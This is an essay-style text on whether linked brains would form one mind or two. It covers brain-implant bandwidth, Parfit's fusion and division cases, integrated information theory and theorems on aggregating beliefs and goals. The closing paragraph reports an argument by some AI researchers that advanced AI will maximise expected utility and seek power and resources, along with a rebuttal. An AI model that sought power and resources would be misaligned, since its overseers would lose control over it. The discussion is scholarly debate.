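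The number of channels in an implant can be a misleading guide to how much it lets people communicate. Neuralink's first human implant, in 2024, had 1,024 electrodes, or one for about every 200,000 callosal fibres. At one bit per second each, they would carry 26 times as much information as speech, but implants do not let people express themselves 26 times faster than talking does. In September 2026 the company Paradromics announced that its first participant, a woman with motor neuron disease, had used her implant to chat with her grandchildren on the phone. This was an achievement because it restored conversation, even though it was no faster than ordinary speech. Electrodes also don't always pick up a useful signal. One of the monkeys that moved the virtual arm had 896 channels in its motor cortex, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues recorded between 156 and 229 neurons from it.

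The user may limit the speed of a brain link more than the hardware does. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) discusses Zheng and Meister's estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second. They count only choices that affect the outcome of a task, so in typing they count which key someone presses but not how hard. The estimate is contested, and speech alone conveys 39 bits per second, so the figure is best read as a rough order of magnitude. If it is roughly right, a person who had to choose each thought before sending it would gain little from millions of extra implant channels.

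That limit applies to deliberate messages. Nobody decides what to send across her own corpus callosum, so the traffic isn't limited by how fast she can choose. Jiang argues that a signal from someone's brain counts as that person's communication only if she selects and confirms it. If the economist and the physicist can each approve what goes out, they keep their privacy, but they are still sending messages and will probably remain two agents. A link that carries everything automatically is more likely to merge them, but it would prevent the economist from keeping his plans for the market crash to himself.

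### Translating between two brains

Capacity is of little use if the receiving brain can't interpret the signal. The experiments avoided this problem by using simple codes. In BrainNet, a flash meant "rotate" because the experimenters had said so. *Listening to speech with a guinea pig-to-human brain-to-brain interface* notes that earlier links with human brains joined areas or senses that did not correspond. A flash can stand for any message that two people agree on in advance, but it can't convey an idea that one of them has never had.

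Some enthusiasts argue that people could learn richer communication without anyone first working out how the brain represents ideas. Engineers would record a person's brain activity while she watched and felt things in virtual reality, and train a software translator to match the activity to the experiences. They would then train it to predict what she was about to say or write. Next, they would connect two people through the translator and let them talk while using it. If an economist thought of "liquidity", a physicist might get an impression of water. The physicist would say so, the economist would explain, and both they and the software would do better next time. People would keep using speech to correct misunderstandings until the new channel worked better than speech. Sotala and Valpola's proposed exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain, relies on learning in a similar way.

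The animal work offers some support for this. The decoder rats learned to use pulses that meant nothing to them at first, and more than half of the cell groups recorded in their touch cortex came to respond differently to the two kinds of signal. Different people's brains also share some patterns. After Ye and colleagues trained their software on four people, it was right 92.5 per cent of the time about which target a fifth person was looking at. However, a flickering light imposes its own rhythm on anyone's visual cortex, and no outside signal does this for people's ideas about inflation.

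The main objection is that two adults' brains encode things differently because the two people have lived different lives. Jiang gives the example of copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would have to suit the second pianist's hands, muscles, sense of touch and habits of correcting mistakes, all at once. This problem doesn't arise between two hemispheres that developed while connected.

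The objection is strongest for physical skills, and Jiang leaves open whether purely factual knowledge could be transferred. Facts may well be easier, since people with very different brains already exchange them in words. Differences between brains don't rule out translation, just as differences between languages don't, but somebody has to learn the correspondence, and no experiment has shown how long this would take for anything as complicated as an expert's understanding of a market.

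Goals could be harder to translate than facts. The proposed translator would learn mainly from what people see, feel and say, and it can check a guess about "liquidity" by asking. It would have much less evidence of how badly the economist wants the money, especially if he would rather not discuss it.

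## Thought experiments about fusing two people

No experiment has joined two people's goals, but philosophers have imagined what might happen if one did. In *Personal Identity* (1971), the British philosopher Derek Parfit described two people whose bodies grow into one while they are unconscious, after which one person wakes up. He used this case of fusion to ask what we should care about in our own futures, but it also raises the question of what the new person would want.

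### What becomes of conflicting desires

The person who wakes up seems to remember both lives. People ordinarily remember only their own experiences, so Parfit introduced a broader term, "q-memory". A woman q-remembers an experience if she seems to remember it, someone (not necessarily her) really had it, and her apparent memory depends on that experience in the way memories normally do. Parfit thought that people with such memories would stop assuming "I did that" and would have to work out whose past they were remembering.

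The new person can keep both sets of memories, but the two sets of desires may clash. Parfit suggested that compatible desires would coexist. If one person likes the architect Palladio and plans to visit Venice, and the other likes the painter Giotto and plans to visit Padua, the new person will have both tastes and both plans. Incompatible desires would cancel out if they were equally strong. Otherwise, the stronger one would survive in a weaker form. If someone who hates red hair and always votes Labour fuses with someone who loves red hair and always votes Conservative, the new person will be a floating voter who is indifferent to red hair.

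Suppose the physicist's wish to publish the equation has a strength of 7 on some scale, and the economist's wish to keep it secret has a strength of 5. On the simplest reading of Parfit's rule, the person they become has a wish to publish it with a strength of 2. That person is one agent and has nobody to bargain with, because the fusion resolved the conflict while both were unconscious.

Parfit gave no argument that desires would combine like this, and they often don't within one person. An alcoholic who longs for a drink and also longs to stay sober is not indifferent to drink. The new voter might likewise feel torn. She would also remember why one of her predecessors voted Labour and why the other voted Conservative, and on reflection she might find one set of reasons much better and end up with firm political views. Combining the desires arithmetically also requires measuring two people's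 desires on the same scale, and it is far from obvious that we can.

Parfit did not put much weight on these details. In *A Response* (1987), he replied to the philosopher Grant Gillett, who found fusion hard even to imagine. Parfit agreed that the case "raises many doubts" and said he had therefore given it "little more than a glance". The cancelling rule is best treated as one guess about how a merger might go.

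### One mind that divides and rejoins

Parfit led up to the fusion case with a more modest one, in which he imagined being able to disconnect his hemispheres as easily as blinking. Near the end of an exam (maths in the original, physics in a later version), he sees two ways of tackling the last problem. He disconnects his hemispheres, works on a different calculation with each hand, then reconnects them and writes out the better answer.

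While he is divided, he has two streams of experience. In the right hand's stream, he can see his left hand writing but is not aware of the thinking behind it, and he may wonder how that work is going. When he reconnects, he suddenly seems to remember doing both calculations, each without any awareness of doing the other. Parfit concluded that a person's mental history could be like a river that sometimes flows around islands, rather than a canal with a single channel.

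In Parfit's exam case, there may be two agents during the calculation if we count them by which mental states interact directly, as Schechter does, but only one if we count sets of goals, because both halves want a good mark. The man had that goal before he divided, so the case cannot show what would happen if two streams rejoined after wanting different things. Parfit also gave each half the power to reunite them, even if the other had come to enjoy its independence, whereas any member of a coalition can leave.

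Parfit did consider inner conflict in a footnote about a man torn between duty and desire who is about to divide into two people. The man hopes that one of them will do his duty while the other does what he wants. The plan fails because each inherits the whole conflict, so the one he picked for duty would be just as tempted as he was. This is a good reason not to think of each side of an inner conflict as a small agent that could live on its own. The economist and the physicist are different, because each had a separate life before the link.

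### Who survives a fusion

Before agreeing to fuse with the physicist, the economist would probably ask whether he would survive. Parfit thought this question mattered less than it seems. He began with a case of division, in which surgeons put each half of a man's brain into a new body, and both of the resulting people have his character and seem to remember his life. The man would have survived if only one half had been transplanted successfully, so it would be odd to count the success of both transplants as a failure. Yet he can't be identical to both people, because they are two different people. Parfit concluded that the man's relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, even if neither of them is him.

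He used fusion to argue that what matters in survival can also come in degrees. His term "psychological connectedness" refers to direct links, such as those between an experience and the memory of it, or between an intention and the action that carries it out. "Psychological continuity" refers to overlapping chains of such links. An old woman who remembers almost nothing of being six is barely connected to that child, but she is continuous with her through the years between. The economist's memories could survive fusion completely while his desires survived only in part, so he would keep much of what matters to him and lose some of it.

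Parfit offered two comparisons to people who would still regard fusion as death. First, many people welcome treatments that change their character, and only the very self-satisfied would think of this as dying. Second, someone about to fuse would have as much control over the new person's actions as someone about to marry has over the couple's. Two people could even try a "trial fusion" first.

Parfit later added that the value of a fusion depends on which features someone loses, as well as how many. If only the struggle for socialism and the music of Wagner give a man's life meaning, he should dread fusing with a Conservative who hates Wagner. Someone else might change just as much and consider all of it an improvement.

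Other accounts of personal identity imply that fusion ends both people. Many philosophers think that a later person is you if she is psychologically continuous with you. On this view, the new person would be both the economist and the physicist, so the economist would be the physicist, which is false. Gustafsson (2018), in *Non-branching personal persistence*, explains that such accounts need an extra clause to rule out branching, though he argues that earlier versions of the clause are inadequate and proposes his own. In Parfit's version, a later person is you if you are continuous with her, nobody else who lives at the same time as you is continuous with her, and nobody else who lives at the same time as her is continuous with you. Neither the economist nor the physicist meets this condition, because they lived at the same time and are both continuous with the new person. If the clause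 is essential to survival, neither survives the fusion.

Gustafsson mentions that a theory without the clause could instead lead to "multiple occupancy", in which more than one person occupies the same body. The economist and the physicist would then both survive the fusion and share every thought afterwards.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes a rival family of views on which survival is purely physical. A later being is you if it has your body, or if it is the same living organism as you. It is hard to say what these views imply when two bodies grow into one. But if implants only linked the economist's and the physicist's brains, both organisms would still exist, so both people would survive however completely their thinking merged.

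We can't tell from any of these views how many agents there would be after the merger. The encyclopedia treats who survives over time and how many people exist at a given moment as separate questions. If Parfit's rule for combining desires is right, there is one agent after the fusion, whether we say the economist survived, partly survived or died. On the multiple-occupancy view, there would be two people but still only one set of beliefs and goals.

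Beings can be separate agents even if they don't survive from one year to the next. Parfit imagined beings who fuse every autumn and divide every spring, so that the word "I" covers only half a year. Two of them might be separate agents all summer even though neither existed the summer before. Beliefs about survival could still affect whether a merger happens, because someone who thinks of merging as death will try to cut the link between the minds early.

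### Merging reasons and merging experiences

Parfit's two people merge in every respect, but a real link might join two people in only some respects. Danaher and Petersen distinguish two dimensions of merging, rational unity and phenomenological unity (the unity of experience). A group's place on each dimension depends on how much its members share and for how long.

Two strangers on a bus have very little rational unity or shared experience. Danaher and Petersen think that intimate partners can form one rational agent for long periods, although neither feels the other's pain. The conjoined Hogan twins come close to the reverse, since they seem to share tastes and touches but fight over dinner. Danaher and Petersen suggest in passing that some conjoined twins have high rational unity, but the Hogans' quarrels are a reason to rank them lower. The Borg, the collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs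 everyone it meets, has a great deal of both kinds of unity.

That scale is hard to apply because conflicting desires don't rule out rational unity. To judge how unified a quarrelling couple is, we would have to know whether they settle the quarrel by weighing the reasons together or by threatening to leave.

In *Mindmelding*, the philosopher William Hirstein proposes a way to merge only the experiences of two people. He accepts that if signals from one Hogan twin's eyes split early in processing, the twins would have similar perceptions rather than a shared one. But if engineers made the split after the brain had produced a conscious perception, there would be only one perception, and each twin could react to it in her own way.

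Cochrane, by contrast, thinks the twins may already share some experiences. Hirstein's proposal is more useful for thinking about a network because it implies that where engineers place the link determines what the two people share. If the economist and the physicist shared the sight of the equation but reacted to it separately, they would have a single experience of it but would still be two people deciding what to do about it.

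The proposal works only if having an experience can be fully separated from reacting to it. This is plausible for seeing a patch of colour but much less so for feeling pain. If how badly someone wants a pain to stop is part of the pain itself, two people who reacted differently would not have had the same pain. Hirstein also recommends using the technique only as a medical tool for learning about mental illness, and only with the patient's consent, because it would severely violate mental privacy.

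### Can a mind be part of a larger mind?

Roelofs, writing about the split brain for the research blog iCog, thinks we often shouldn't choose between one mind and two in cases like these. A head contains one brain, eight or so lobes, and billions of neurons, and there is no need to choose among them, because the neurons make up the lobes and the lobes make up the brain. Roelofs thinks the same is true of minds. On this view, each hemisphere is conscious, and the whole brain is conscious because its hemispheres are conscious and interact as they do. Cutting the corpus callosum would make the larger mind less unified without changing any deep fact about how many minds there are.

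Roelofs also accepts the consequence that Nagel found absurd, and holds that each hemisphere is in turn made up of smaller conscious parts.

Many people find it very hard to believe that the two conscious hemispheres and the one conscious brain could be the same thing described in two ways. If each hemisphere is somebody and the whole brain is somebody, it seems that these must be different somebodies. Roelofs calls this the "Anti-Combination intuition" and traces it back to Plotinus in the third century. Philosophers including Descartes and Brentano used it to argue for an immaterial soul. They reasoned that the mind is not material, because everything material has parts and a mind cannot. More recent philosophers who reject the soul have kept the intuition. Hilary Putnam stipulated that no conscious being can be part of another, and others have dismissed theories of consciousness because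 those theories would allow a conscious being to consist of other conscious beings.

Roelofs treats the intuition as a fact about human psychology that we should explain and eventually get past. History lends this view some support, since an intuition that led so many people to believe in immaterial souls may not be a reliable guide to brains. But the comparison with lobes and neurons is weaker than it looks. We can see how neurons make up a brain, because arranging them in the right way is all it takes for there to be one. If the economist sees red and the physicist hears a bell, it is not at all clear why there should also be an experience of seeing red and hearing the bell together. Roelofs acknowledges that this is the same difficulty that panpsychists, who think consciousness is a general feature of matter, call the combination problem.

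In a talk on joint work with Roelofs, Sebo distinguishes two ways minds could be connected. "Networked" minds share states directly, as when one person's experience enters another's memory. "Combined" minds overlap or are built out of one another. Sebo borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's comparison of the self to a centre of gravity. When people climb into a pile, each person has a centre of gravity and so does the pile, and we use whichever one helps explain what will fall over. In the same way, the economist, the physicist and the linked pair might each have a self.

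Sebo also argues that connected minds still owe each other consideration for as long as they disagree. He imagines a man who by day wants to stay sober but at night wants to drink. Sebo thinks the daytime self should try to compromise with the night-time self and use force only as a last resort. On this view, the physicist could not override the economist just because their link was very strong. Not everyone would accept this, since people usually praise a drinker who locks up the whisky in the morning.

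Even if composite minds are possible, it still matters whether the economist would cut the link to protect his profit, and we cannot infer that from Roelofs's view.

### A sudden switch or a gradual merger?

Integrated information theory leads to a very different answer, that a conscious brain cannot be part of a larger conscious network. In this theory, phi is a measure of how much a system's parts influence one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. Under the theory's exclusion rule, when systems overlap, only the one with the highest phi is conscious.

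The neuroscientist Christof Koch applied the rule to split brains at a symposium in March 2026, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026). As a surgeon cuts through the corpus callosum, phi for the whole cortex falls. Eventually, cutting a few more fibres takes it below the phi of one of the hemispheres, and Koch says that one mind then becomes two.

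Running the process in reverse gives a prediction for the economist and the physicist. The numbers in this table are invented, and for simplicity, the phi of each brain taken alone is assumed to stay the same when the link is added.

| Stage of linking | Economist's brain | Physicist's brain | Both brains together | What is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few fibres | 100 | 90 | 60 | Each brain separately |
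| Many fibres | 100 | 90 | 95 | Each brain separately |
| A few more | 100 | 90 | 101 | Only the pair |

In the middle row, the pair has a higher phi than the physicist's brain but a lower one than the economist's. The economist's brain overlaps with the pair, so it excludes the pair from being conscious, and the physicist's brain remains conscious on its own. Once the pair's phi reaches 101, the pair excludes both individual brains. A few extra fibres would end the economist's separate consciousness, even though his brain was doing almost exactly what it had done a moment earlier.

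In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gave a reason to be suspicious of such sudden changes. He imagined a range of cases in which surgeons replace a person's cells with cells like Greta Garbo's, from only a few cells to all of them, which would produce someone just like Garbo. If there must always be a definite answer about who wakes up, then somewhere in this range replacing a few more cells determines whether the original person survives. Parfit found this very hard to believe, especially as nobody could ever discover where the line was. He preferred to say that in the middle cases the question has no real answer.

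The objection is weaker against integrated information theory than against the view Parfit had in mind. The theory explains why the line is where it is, just as the rules of an election explain why one extra vote can change the government. Parfit was also asking who survives, while the exclusion rule concerns how many conscious minds there are at one time. Still, everyone can see the consequences of an election result, and it is not clear that anybody could notice the economist's consciousness being replaced by the pair's.

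Roelofs, like Danaher and Petersen, thinks unity comes in degrees, so there would be no such moment. Each new fibre would let the two people have slightly more of their experiences together. If Koch is right, the economist could safely accept almost any number of connections and then lose his separate consciousness at the next one, whereas on Roelofs's view no single connection would be so dangerous.

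Even a sudden merger of consciousness would not have to produce a single agent. Koch suggests that everyday experience depends on a region towards the back of the cortex. If so, the theory seems to allow that linking the backs of two brains might produce one subject while leaving the planning areas at the front almost separate. Supporters of the theory also generally think that an ordinary digital computer has very little phi, whatever software it runs. If they are right, two emulations on such a computer could merge into one agent without having any human-like experience to merge.

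### What experiments could test

Engineers linking two emulations could add connections in steps. After each step, they could show the economist and the physicist one word each and ask whether the words matched. This would reveal whether the pair's ability to share information grew steadily or suddenly.

Split-brain surgery is a very rough version of this experiment. Koch thinks the results support his prediction, because patients with complete cuts show a disconnection syndrome and BT\*, with his centimetre of fibres, does not. But comparing almost no connection with a small connection can't distinguish a sudden change from a rapid but continuous one, and BT\*'s brain may have reorganised before anyone tested him.

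At the same symposium, de Haan directly challenged Koch's starting point by defending the conclusion that Pinto's team had drawn. If he is right, the theory's prediction of two minds is doubtful. Miller reported that his team had given new patients a version of Pinto's task while tracking their eye movements, and had found no sign of unified control. This is evidence against de Haan's reading, though a lack of unified control need not mean that there are two subjects.

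The exclusion rule itself is much harder to test. A sudden improvement in matching words would not prove that two subjects had become one, because two people can also start to cooperate well once a telephone line is clear enough. Asking the linked pair how many of them there were would not help either, because one subject with access to everything could give the same answer as two subjects who each had access to everything. Their memories after unlinking would not settle the question, since both people would remember the same scenes in either case.

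Memory could be more informative if the merger had failed. Parfit's exam candidate remembers doing each calculation without being aware of the other, which is good evidence that his experience was divided. Researchers can also check whether measures of integration fall when people are under anaesthesia and rise when they wake. If they do, that would support the general idea that consciousness depends on integration, but it would not show that a larger conscious system stops the smaller ones inside it from being conscious.

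Claims about desires are easier to test. Suppose that before the link, the physicist would pay up to £70,000 to publish the equation and the economist would want at least £50,000 to agree. If Parfit's rule is right and their desires partly cancel, the person they become should be willing to pay about £20,000 to publish. Two people who bargained efficiently would also be willing to pay an outsider up to £20,000 between them, so that price alone would not prove there was one agent. But in a bargain the economist would still want at least £50,000 in compensation, whereas if the link had made them a single agent, there would be nobody to compensate.

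## When several sets of beliefs and goals reduce to one

If the economist and the physicist still want different things after engineers have linked their minds, they need some way to reach decisions. Economists and philosophers have proved several theorems about when a group can combine its members' beliefs and goals into one set. The theorems concern idealised agents, who never miscalculate or contradict themselves, so applying the results to brains requires further argument.

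### How consistent people make an inconsistent group

The simplest way to combine judgments is to vote. Suppose three linked colleagues vote on whether the equation is correct (p), whether the market will crash this year if the equation is correct (if p then q), and whether the market will crash this year (q).

| | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
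| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of them is consistent. Ben trusts the equation but expects no crash, so he denies that a correct equation means a crash. Cleo thinks a correct equation would mean a crash, but she doesn't believe the equation. But by majority vote, the group holds that the equation is correct, that a correct equation means a crash, and that there will be no crash. It could sell its shares because of the first two judgments and buy them back because of the third.

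This problem is called the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, the philosophers List and Pettit (2002) give a more startling example, in which three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. Each worker doubts a different one of these points, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet two of the three accept each point, so if the company reasons from the majority view on each, it will make a sacrifice that every worker opposes.

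List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't specific to majority voting. They considered any procedure that meets three conditions:

- *Universal domain.* It accepts every possible combination of views, as long as each member's own views are consistent and complete.
- *Anonymity.* It gives every member the same influence.
- *Systematicity.* The group's verdict on a statement depends only on the members' verdicts on that statement, and the rule is the same for every statement.

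No such procedure can guarantee that the group will answer every question, never contradict itself, and accept whatever follows from its other judgments. The theorem applies to any group of two or more that has to judge two separate statements and whether both are true.

The table above shows the problem for three people. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of votes for a statement can determine whether the group accepts it. If two votes are enough, the group accepts the majority views, which contradict each other. If they are not, it must reject both "p" and "if p then q". In logic, rejecting "if p then q" means holding that p is true and q is false, so the group would both deny and affirm that the equation is correct.

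A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to give something up. It can vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion, though its members may disagree about which statements are the premises. It can let one person decide when the votes conflict, which is roughly the role of company directors. It can also hope that discussion brings its members' views into line. If the members can line up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other, the majority will always agree with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. The group can also act only on unanimous judgments, but List and Pettit warn that this would often leave it unable to do anything.

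The workers' company shows why a group can count as an agent in addition to its members. If it reasons from the premises that a majority accepts, its judgments are consistent and include one that no member shares.

The theorem rules out only links that poll the economist and the physicist separately on each question. A link could instead let their reasons affect each other before either reaches a verdict. An ordinary brain also has to form one view from the activity of many parts, and it presumably does so without giving every part an equal vote.

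Degrees of belief avoid the contradiction, because the average of several people's probabilities still obeys the rules of probability. But the group's answer can depend on whether it averages before or after updating on new evidence, which would not happen with a single agent. Suppose the economist gives a crash a probability of 0.9 and the physicist gives it 0.1, so their average is 0.5. Both then see a warning sign that is nine times as likely if a crash is coming as if it isn't. Updating the average gives 0.9. If they update separately, they reach about 0.99 and 0.5, which average to about 0.74.

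### Adding up goals

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about combining goals. It uses utility, a number for how much someone wants an outcome. The expected utility of a risky option is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The theorem has four conditions.

1. Each member ranks options by their expected utility.
2. The group does too.
3. If every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group.
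4. The members and the group all use the same probabilities.

If these conditions hold, the group's utility, W, is a weighted sum of the members' utilities (apart from a constant, which makes no difference to its choices):

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Here U₁ is the first member's utility and w₁ is the weight the group gives it. If the group must also adopt any member's preference when nobody else objects, every weight is positive.

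In the earlier example, the physicist's wish to publish has a strength of 7 and the economist's wish for secrecy has a strength of 5. With equal weights, the pair will publish, as under Parfit's rule. If the economist's weight is 0.6 and the physicist's is 0.4, the pair will choose secrecy, because its weighted strength is 3 and that of publishing is 2.8. The theorem does not determine which weights to use or how to measure both people's desires on one scale.

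Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't show that groups turn into single agents, because its second condition assumes the group already ranks its options as a single agent would. The economist Peter Diamond objected to this condition in 1967. Suppose two friends have one concert ticket and want it equally. They may well prefer tossing a coin to simply giving the ticket to one of them, because the toss gives both a chance. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is the same either way, so it gives them no reason to toss.

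Diamond's objection suggests a way to tell one agent from two. A woman choosing between two of her own ambitions might toss a coin because she can't decide, but she doesn't owe each ambition a fair chance. If the linked pair insisted on tossing coins to be fair, that would be some evidence that they were still two agents.

### A bet that both of them want

The fourth condition, shared probabilities, matters more than it may seem. Suppose again that the economist gives a crash a probability of 0.9 and the physicist gives it 0.1. They consider a bet in which she pays him 10 if the market crashes and he pays her 10 if it doesn't. For simplicity, the amounts are also utilities.

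| | If there is a crash | If there is no crash | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | +10 | −10 | +8, by his probabilities |
| Physicist | −10 | +10 | +8, by hers |
| Equally weighted sum | 0 | 0 | 0, by anyone's |

Both want to bet, and each would pay a fee of up to 8 to do so. But a group that maximised the equally weighted sum would expect no gain from the bet and would refuse to pay any fee, so it would turn down something that all its members wanted.

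Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the group gives the economist a weight of 0.9 and also adopts his view that the probability of a crash is 0.9. It now values the bet at 6.4 and accepts. But suppose that in another bet the economist gains 1 if there is a crash and loses 8 if there isn't, while the physicist loses 8 if there is a crash and gains 1 if there isn't. (An outsider keeps the other 7.) Each expects to gain 0.1, but the group values the bet at −0.62 and declines. In 1995 Philippe Mongin proved more generally that when people's beliefs and goals both differ, a group with a single set of probabilities and utilities can't always respect their unanimous preferences, except in special cases such as dictatorship.

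Once both people give a crash the same probability, one person's expected gain from the original bet is the other's expected loss. If they settle on 0.5, each expects to gain nothing, so neither has a reason to bet. If they settle on 0.9, the economist still expects to gain 8, but the physicist expects to lose 8 and will refuse.

So each wanted to bet because he or she thought the other was wrong. Economists call this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity", and some think a group is right to ignore it. A linked pair that ignored it would act more like one agent, but as long as the two disagreed about the crash, both would have a reason to bet with each other secretly.

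### Can a link merge beliefs and leave goals apart?

A theorem that the economist Robert Aumann published in 1976 suggests that a fast link might remove such disagreements. A person's prior is the set of probabilities she assigns before seeing any evidence. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, update it correctly, and have common knowledge of the probabilities they now give to some event, those probabilities must be equal.

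Suppose the physicist knows that the economist started from the same prior and reasons correctly. When he says 0.9, he must have seen evidence that she hasn't, so she should raise her estimate. When she announces her new figure, he learns something about her evidence. The economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that such an exchange must end in agreement if there are finitely many possibilities.

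Two people can agree without sharing what they know. If someone tosses two fair coins and shows one to each of them, both will say the probability that the coins match is 0.5. They agree and have nothing to correct, although together they have seen enough to know the answer. A link that let each of them see the other's coin would settle the question. So a rich link could do more than Aumann's theorem requires, because it could carry evidence as well as conclusions.

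But sharing evidence doesn't give people the same prior. If the economist has always thought crashes common and the physicist has always thought them rare, they could share all their evidence and still assign different probabilities to a crash. A link might eventually make their priors converge by changing how each brain forms expectations, but that would already be a partial merger, and it doesn't follow from Aumann's theorem.

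The theorem also doesn't cover goals, and merging beliefs doesn't logically require merging goals. Even two identical copies of the economist who agreed on every probability might each want the profit for himself.

Engineers might not be able to merge only the beliefs in a real brain. The economist's wish for money may affect how likely he thinks a crash is, and a connection that carried his expectations might carry some of the wish too. Some goals also depend on beliefs. If the economist wants secrecy partly because he fears that publication would cause a panic, the physicist's evidence might convince him otherwise. He might then mind less about publishing, though he would still want to provide for his children.

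Goals can also hinder agreement. The economist could profit by persuading the physicist that a crash is unlikely, so she has a reason to doubt what he tells her. He could not mislead her this way if the link carried his beliefs automatically, but if he could choose what to send, his goals might prevent their beliefs from ever merging.

### More weight for the better forecaster

People who can't agree on probabilities can still make a deal. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) studied what happens when two people with different beliefs design a machine to act for both. They looked for Pareto-optimal plans, meaning that no other plan would be better for one person without being worse for the other. Each person judges the plans by their own beliefs.

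In the paper's example, Alice and Bob will share a cake but don't yet know its colour. Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. If they agree to split the cake, each gets 20. If they agree instead that Alice gets all of a red cake and Bob gets all of a green one, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan.

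A machine that gave them fixed weights could not carry out this plan. If Alice's weight was between one third and two thirds, it would always split the cake. With a lower weight for her it would always give the cake to Bob, and with a higher one it would always give it to Alice. (At exactly one third or two thirds it would be indifferent between two of these results, but Critch and Russell show that this doesn't help.)

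They proved that a Pareto-optimal plan has to change the weights as evidence comes in. At each stage, the machine multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person had assigned to the observations so far. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the new weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1, so Alice counts for nine times as much as Bob. The machine also uses each person's own beliefs to judge what would be good for them. If Alice and Bob had started with the same beliefs, the weights would never change, and the result would be Harsanyi's fixed sum.

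The weights can change quickly. Suppose the economist and the physicist start with equal weights, and then five events happen. If he had given each a probability of 0.9 and she had given each 0.5, his weight would be about 19 times hers. He would have nearly all the influence over whether they published, even if none of the events were related to the equation.

Critch and Russell also show that a single agent would choose such a plan if it had the right beliefs and goals. This agent is unsure whether it is in a world that works as Alice expects, where it cares only about Alice, or one that works as Bob expects, where it cares only about Bob. A red cake makes it more confident that it is in Alice's world. An observer could therefore explain everything the pair did with one set of beliefs and goals, even though neither Alice nor Bob has those beliefs or goals.

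This doesn't make the pair a single agent, because the person who loses influence may not accept the loss. Critch and Russell point out that people must still be willing to keep to the contract once its hidden bets have been settled. In their model, Alice and Bob set up the machine and then leave everything to it. But the physicist would still be there after five bad forecasts, and she might prefer to cut the link because she had so little influence left. A Pareto-optimal deal also need not be fair, since the theorem allows any starting weights, including ones that give one person all the weight.

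### Groups in which everyone has a veto

The economist and the physicist could act only when both approve, instead of weighing their desires against each other. Such groups have incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options, they neither prefer one nor regard the two as equally good.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, calls this a preferential gap and distinguishes it from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

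In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) imagines an agent that likes mushroom pizza and pepperoni pizza and always keeps whichever it has. It chooses as a committee would if one member wanted mushrooms, the other wanted pepperoni, and either could veto a swap. No single utility function describes these choices. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any consistent preferences among a finite number of options. He suggests that a market is such a committee, because traders exchange goods only when nobody loses, and that a human being may be one too.

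If he is right about humans, the economist was a committee before anyone linked him to the physicist, and adding her might only make the committee larger. But the mathematics doesn't show that the members of such a committee exist. Nau proves in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that if we drop completeness from a standard set of axioms, a person's preferences are represented by a set of expected utilities instead of one. An undecided person can fit this description without containing several agents.

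Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind about whether such committees would last. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that the members can gain by agreeing to give up some of their vetoes. In the paper's example, John and David have to share a pizza.

| | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni pizza to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy for it, John refuses, and if they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni, David refuses. They may therefore never get from mushroom to pepperoni. They could get there if John agreed to allow the first swap in exchange for David allowing the second. One offer may be more common than the other, so to keep the deal balanced they may have to decide at random whether to allow a swap.

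This example uses invented numbers. Suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they have mushroom, there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will offer them anchovy. If they have anchovy, there is a 40 per cent chance that someone will offer them pepperoni. John gives up his veto, and David tosses a coin to decide whether to give up his.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John expects | David expects |
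|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With both vetoes | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| With the contract | 40% | 50% | 10% | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Both men gain from this contract, and Wentworth and Lorell conclude that committee members have an incentive to keep signing such contracts until the group acts on a single utility function. In this example, that function would give John a weight of one third and David a weight of two thirds, so anchovy and pepperoni would have the same value and mushroom would have less. An observer who saw the pair always swap mushroom for anchovy, but swap anchovy for pepperoni only half the time, might well think one person was choosing.

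### Does a rational group need a single utility function?

Wentworth and Lorell were contributing to a larger dispute about "coherence arguments". Some AI researchers argue that agents who don't maximise expected utility will knowingly end up worse off than they needed to be. They conclude that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility and will probably seek power and resources. Thornley replies that no theorem proves the first claim. According to the best-known theorem in the dispute, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, agents maximise expected utility if and only if their preferences satisfy four axioms. One axiom is completeness, and the theorem doesn't show that agents who violate it will lose anything.

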